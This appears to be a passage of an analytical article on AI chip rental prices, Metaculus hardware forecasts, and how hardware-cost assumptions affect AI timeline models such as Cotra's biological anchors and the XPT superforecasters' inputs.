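The composite hardly moved while contracts became much more expensive. A likely reason is that cloud companies seldom change their posted hourly prices. When demand rises, they run out of chips before they raise those prices, and SemiAnalysis marked on-demand H100s as sold out from February. Posted prices are then misleading in the same way as the launch prices of graphics cards in 2021, because buyers can't get the chips at those prices.

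SemiAnalysis attributes the rise to demand for AI agents and image and video generators, and to a jump in memory prices. Higher memory prices made servers more expensive, so some cloud companies delayed new data centres, which tightened supply further. SemiAnalysis sells data on this market and helps to arrange rentals, so it has a stake in it, but the rise is far too large to be explained by how SemiAnalysis describes it.

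For the B200, the SemiAnalysis index was $3.68 an hour in April 2026. The change since late 2025 is harder to determine because SemiAnalysis limits its B200 contract history to paying subscribers. It reported that customers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September. Spheron's *NVIDIA B200 Price 2026* (2026) lists the cloud company's own on-demand price as $10.17 an hour on 16 November 2026. That is one seller's price for short-term use, so it can't be compared with the April index to measure a rise.

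The B200 was still the better deal, with a dollar of rent buying about 1.7 times as much dense BF16 computing as on an H100, according to the composite indexes. But the middle of the range for one-year H100 contracts rose from $1.70 in October to $2.40 in April, so a developer signing a new contract got 29% less computing per dollar than six months earlier. Epoch AI's 49% growth rate doesn't reflect these rental prices, because it covers purchases and stops at the end of 2025.

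### Which forecasts the chip data can judge

The 2018 question on the cheapest teraflop was ambiguous, but if it meant FP32 speed and launch prices, an unofficial check suggests the median forecast of $26.50 was about right. AI Impacts gave a figure of $0.03 per gigaflop, or about $30 per teraflop, and found nothing cheaper among later launches up to early 2020.

Two G3D Mark forecasts failed when compared with PassMark results, and data on AI chips can't change that. Metaculus users' median forecasts rose by 7% in seven months, which implies a doubling time of about 6.4 years. The doubling time in AI Impacts' older PassMark data was 3.7 years, so overestimating technical progress doesn't explain why the forecasts failed.

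The forecast for a $400 NVIDIA card in December 2030 looks pessimistic, since it implies that price-performance will double about every 6.7 years after inflation, which is slower than every estimate in the first table. But it could still be right if NVIDIA focuses on data-centre chips and makes only small improvements to its $400 cards.

Chip prices can't show whether the forecasts about supercomputers or the largest training run are accurate, because those outcomes also depend on how much governments and companies spend. They are also irrelevant to whether a Chinese factory will reach a given transistor density. None of the Metaculus questions discussed here covers how much BF16 or FP8 performance a dollar will buy on a data-centre chip, or the price of using one for an hour, so it is unknown whether Metaculus users would have forecast those prices well.

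## What hardware costs change in AI timeline models

Some models of AI timelines estimate when developers will be able to afford enough computation to train transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. Cheaper hardware makes that date earlier, but in the models described here, assumptions about spending and algorithms change the date more than hardware prices do.

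### The biological anchors model

The best-known model of this kind comes from a draft report that Ajeya Cotra published at Open Philanthropy in 2020. It combines four quantities: the computation needed to train transformative AI with 2020 algorithms, FLOP per dollar, spending on the largest training run, and algorithmic progress.

The computation needed to train transformative AI is by far the most uncertain input, and Cotra estimated it by analogy with biology. According to Epoch AI's summary of the report, the lowest estimate, or "anchor", is the computation a human brain does from birth to age 32, with a median of about 10²⁸ FLOP after adjustments. The highest, about 10⁴¹ FLOP, is the computation done by all nervous systems since the first neurons evolved. The anchors in between are based on training a neural network with roughly the brain's processing power, which takes 10³² to 10³⁷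 FLOP depending on how much data is needed to tell whether a change to the network helped. Cotra gave each anchor a weight and reserved 10% for the possibility that all of them are far too low.

The other three quantities multiply:

effective compute = FLOP per dollar × dollars spent × algorithmic gain

The chance that transformative AI is affordable in a given year is the chance that it requires no more than that year's effective compute.

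Cotra's projection starts in 2025 with 4 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar and a $1 billion training run, and assumes that each doubles every 2.5 years. By 2040, after six doublings, each has grown 64-fold, so a $64 billion run at 2.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per dollar buys 1.6 × 10³⁰ FLOP. If better algorithms halve the computation required every three years, they add a factor of 32, for about 5 × 10³¹ effective FLOP. That is far more than the lowest anchor requires and about half the median for the least demanding neural network.

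Cotra also capped FLOP per dollar at 10²⁴ and spending at 1% of the largest economy's GDP, a share based on the Manhattan and Apollo projects. At the rates above, spending would reach its cap in the late 2040s.

### The superforecasters' inputs

In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT) with 89 experts and 80 superforecasters, people with strong forecasting records. One question asked for the lowest price of one gigaflop (GFLOPS) on a widely used processor by the end of 2024, 2030 and 2050. *XPT forecasts on (some) biological anchors inputs* (Hadshar 2023), a post co-written with the Institute, converted the answers into Cotra's units. Just over 30 superforecasters answered each of the relevant questions.

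| Input | Cotra | Superforecasters' median (90% range) |
|---|---|---|
| FLOP per dollar | 4 × 10¹⁷, revised to 3.8 × 10¹⁸ in 2022 | 7 × 10¹⁷ (3.6 × 10¹⁷ to 1.5 × 10¹⁸) |
| Price halving time | 2.5 years | 4.1 years (2.6 to 7.5) |
| Largest training run | $1 billion | $35 million ($10 million to $70 million) |
| Doubling time of spending | 2.5 years | 8.4 years (6.7 to 11.2) |
| Halving time of computation required | 2 to 3.5 years | 1.6 years (1.5 to 3.4) |

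Cotra's starting values are for 2025 and the superforecasters' are for 2024.

Cotra's 2022 revision raised her estimate of FLOP per dollar almost tenfold through three corrections, only the first of which reflects better chips. She had used NVIDIA's V100 as her reference, and the newer A100 was two to three times as powerful per dollar. She had also used rental prices, but big companies pay two to three times less. Finally, utilisation had risen from about a third to a half. Using the midpoints of the ranges, the combined increase is 2.5 × 2.5 × 1.5, or about 9.4 times.

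The XPT question used the retail price at a chip's release, which excludes bulk discounts. Hadshar thinks this explains most of the 5.4-fold gap between the superforecasters' figure and Cotra's revised one. But a two- to threefold discount still leaves a gap of about two- to threefold, and the one-year difference in dates explains only a little of that.

Old data probably explain some of the rest. Many forecasters relied on an outdated Wikipedia article cited in the question, so they predicted prices for 2024 worse than those already available in 2022. One team reported that five of its eight forecasters had used faulty data.

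The halving times also differ because Cotra expected a one-time sixfold gain from designing chips for machine learning, and the XPT question didn't cover such gains. Spending less of the chip's cost on moving data would give a factor of 3, and using 8-bit numbers instead of 16-bit would give a factor of 2. *Transformative AI and Compute* lists the sources of a 144-fold improvement that Cotra thought possible over about 20 years: a factor of 3 from more efficient transistors, 6 from machine-learning designs, and 8 from cheaper production and lower mark-ups as chip designs stabilise. That is a doubling time of 2.8 years. Without the factor of 6, it would be 4.4 years, close to the superforecasters' 4.1.

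For later decades, Hadshar attributes the disagreement mostly to new technologies such as optical computing, which Cotra thought could eventually cut prices by orders of magnitude. Some superforecasters also mentioned these technologies, but others expected physical limits or a war over Taiwan to slow progress. Cotra called her hardware estimates "unusually unstable" and thought a conversation with a hardware expert could easily change her mind. *A comment on Ajeya Cotra’s draft report on AI timelines* argues that prices are unlikely to halve every 2.5 years for 50 years. So far, prices have fallen at Cotra's rate, according to Epoch's long-run estimate.

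### Who was closer on price

In an early, unofficial check, Hadshar found that Epoch's estimate of FLOP per dollar in 2023 was already above the superforecasters' 90% range for the end of 2024. Hadshar concluded that Cotra's revised figure was bound to be more accurate.

The result depends partly on how one converts a chip's price into FLOP per dollar. Ignoring running costs, a $30,000 H100 that runs in BF16 for three years at one-third utilisation delivers about 1.0 × 10¹⁸ FLOP per dollar, which is within the superforecasters' range. Five years at 50% utilisation would give 2.6 × 10¹⁸, well above that range. A forecaster could therefore predict the price of a GFLOPS correctly and still appear wrong because of the lifetime and utilisation assumed in the conversion.

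It is unclear whether the Forecasting Research Institute has scored the GFLOPS question. Its 2025 accuracy report covers 38 of the tournament's 172 questions, and the summary, *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk*, gives no result for hardware prices. The summary does report that superforecasters had given an average probability of only 9.7% to the progress AI made on four benchmarks.

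### The effect on the timeline

Hadshar put the superforecasters' inputs into Cotra's model and left her estimate of the computation required unchanged.

| Inputs | Affordable by 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Implied median |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cotra | 8% | 46% | 78% | 2050 |
| Superforecasters, median | 3% | 20% | 60% | about 2090 |
| Superforecasters, most aggressive | 6% | 32% | 71% | about 2065 |
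| Superforecasters, most conservative | 1% | 7% | 31% | after 2100 |

The superforecasters themselves gave transformative AI a 3.75% chance of arriving by 2070, much lower than the roughly 35% the model gives with their inputs. They defined transformative AI as AI that causes economic growth of more than 15% in a year.

According to Hadshar, slower growth in spending was the biggest cause of the 40-year shift, and the slower fall in hardware prices was the other main one. The superforecasters' starting figure of 7 × 10¹⁷ FLOP per dollar didn't contribute. Cotra's 46% evidently rests on her original figure of 4 × 10¹⁷, since Epoch's summary gave almost the same probabilities three months before she revised it. The superforecasters' figure is higher than that, so on its own it would have shortened the timeline slightly.

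The published inputs allow a rough estimate of the effect of hardware alone. By 2050, Cotra's original inputs give 4.1 × 10²⁰ FLOP per dollar, 8.6 times the superforecasters' 4.8 × 10¹⁹. The spending inputs differ far more, by a factor of 1,800, with Cotra's at about $500 billion and the superforecasters' at $275 million.

If hardware prices followed the superforecasters' forecast and Cotra's other assumptions stayed the same, developers in 2050 would have the effective compute she expected for 2046 or 2047. Her probability rises by about two percentage points a year between 2030 and 2050, so the change in hardware prices alone would lower her 46% for 2050 to roughly 40%. Developers would reach the effective compute she expected for 2050 about five years later than she forecast. Changing only her spending assumptions to match the superforecasters' forecast would delay it by about 13 years.

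Both delays are longer if algorithms stop improving, because only hardware and spending can then close the gap. Cotra capped the algorithmic gain at 10-fold to 100,000-fold, depending on the anchor. If algorithms had reached their cap by 2050, the delays would be about 11 years for hardware and 21 for spending. The caps also help explain why the superforecasters' optimism about algorithms did so little to offset their other inputs.

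A second substitution moved the median date from 2036 to 2065 with no change in hardware prices. It used a similar model, released by Epoch AI in 2023, that estimates the computation required from scaling laws, the measured relationships between computation and an AI model's performance. Hadshar replaced the timeline model's figures for spending and algorithmic progress with the superforecasters', but didn't use the GFLOPS forecast because it didn't match any of the model's inputs. Spending growth again had the largest effect. Epoch assumed that spending would grow 34% to 91% a year, while the superforecasters' forecasts implied 6% to 11%.

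### How far a price error moves the date

For a one-off error in FLOP per dollar, the delay is approximately

delay in years = log₂(size of the error) ÷ doublings of effective compute per year

Under Cotra's inputs, which include algorithms halving the compute requirement every three years, effective compute doubles about 1.13 times a year until spending reaches its ceiling. If hardware is half as cost-effective as expected before then, the forecast date moves back by about 11 months. A tenfold error delays it by about three years, and a 57% error, like the Metaculus community's for June 2021, would delay it by about seven months. In 2022, Cotra shortened her timeline by ten years, from 2050 to 2040, and her tenfold revision that year could explain three or four of those years.

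An error in the rate of improvement is more serious because it compounds. Over 25 years, a halving time of 2.5 years makes computing 1,024 times cheaper, while one of 4.1 years makes it only 68 times cheaper. Cotra used a single halving time rather than a range. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, criticised this choice because it leaves out much of the uncertainty about prices and makes the model overconfident.

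### Hardware prices in newer models

In 2023 Tom Davidson extended Cotra's approach to include AI that speeds up AI research. That moved the median from 2053 to 2043, according to Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), a retrospective on Cotra's model. This ten-year shift is about twice the five-year delay that comes from using the superforecasters' hardware prices.

In 2025 John Crox compared Davidson's inputs with Epoch's data and found that effective compute had grown 10.7-fold a year, rather than the 3.6-fold Cotra and Davidson had expected. Both had been close on hardware prices and spending. Their main error was underestimating algorithmic progress, which had tripled the value of each FLOP every year instead of raising it by about 30%. Cotra had relied mainly on one study of image classifiers and had said she had researched this input least. With Epoch's numbers,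 Davidson's model predicts artificial general intelligence (AI that can broadly match human abilities) in 2030.

The table shows each factor's share of the doublings in effective compute. The recent figures combine the 10.7-fold growth with Epoch's doubling times for price-performance, which are 2.5 years in the long run and 1.7 years for 2023–2025.

| Source of growth | Cotra, from 2025 | Cotra, after spending reaches its ceiling | Recent data |
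|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware prices | 35% | 52% | 12–17% |
| Spending (in recent data, also longer training runs) | 35% | 5% | 37–42% |
| Algorithms | 29% | 43% | 46% |

At the recent pace, effective compute doubles about 3.4 times a year, so a twofold error in hardware cost moves a model's forecast date by only three or four months. If AI takes over more of the research, algorithms may improve faster, and the same error would move the date by even less.

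Hardware prices matter more if transformative AI takes decades. Spending can't outgrow the economy forever, and once its growth slows, cheaper chips have to supply a larger share of the growth in compute. The blogger Nostalgebraist objected that Cotra's whole model was little more than a wrapper around the assumption that Moore's law continues. *Astral Codex Ten* replies that transformative AI now looks likely to arrive before Moore's law breaks down, which would make the assumption fairly harmless. If that short timeline is wrong, the price of hardware in the 2040s again becomes one of the model's most important inputs.

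Cotra, Epoch and Crox all based their hardware prices on measured trends and their own judgement, not on Metaculus forecasts. The XPT results somewhat support that choice. The Forecasting Research Institute found that individual forecasters did worse than a simple extrapolation of the current trend. Their median forecast was considerably more accurate, but the institute found no evidence that it beat the extrapolation.
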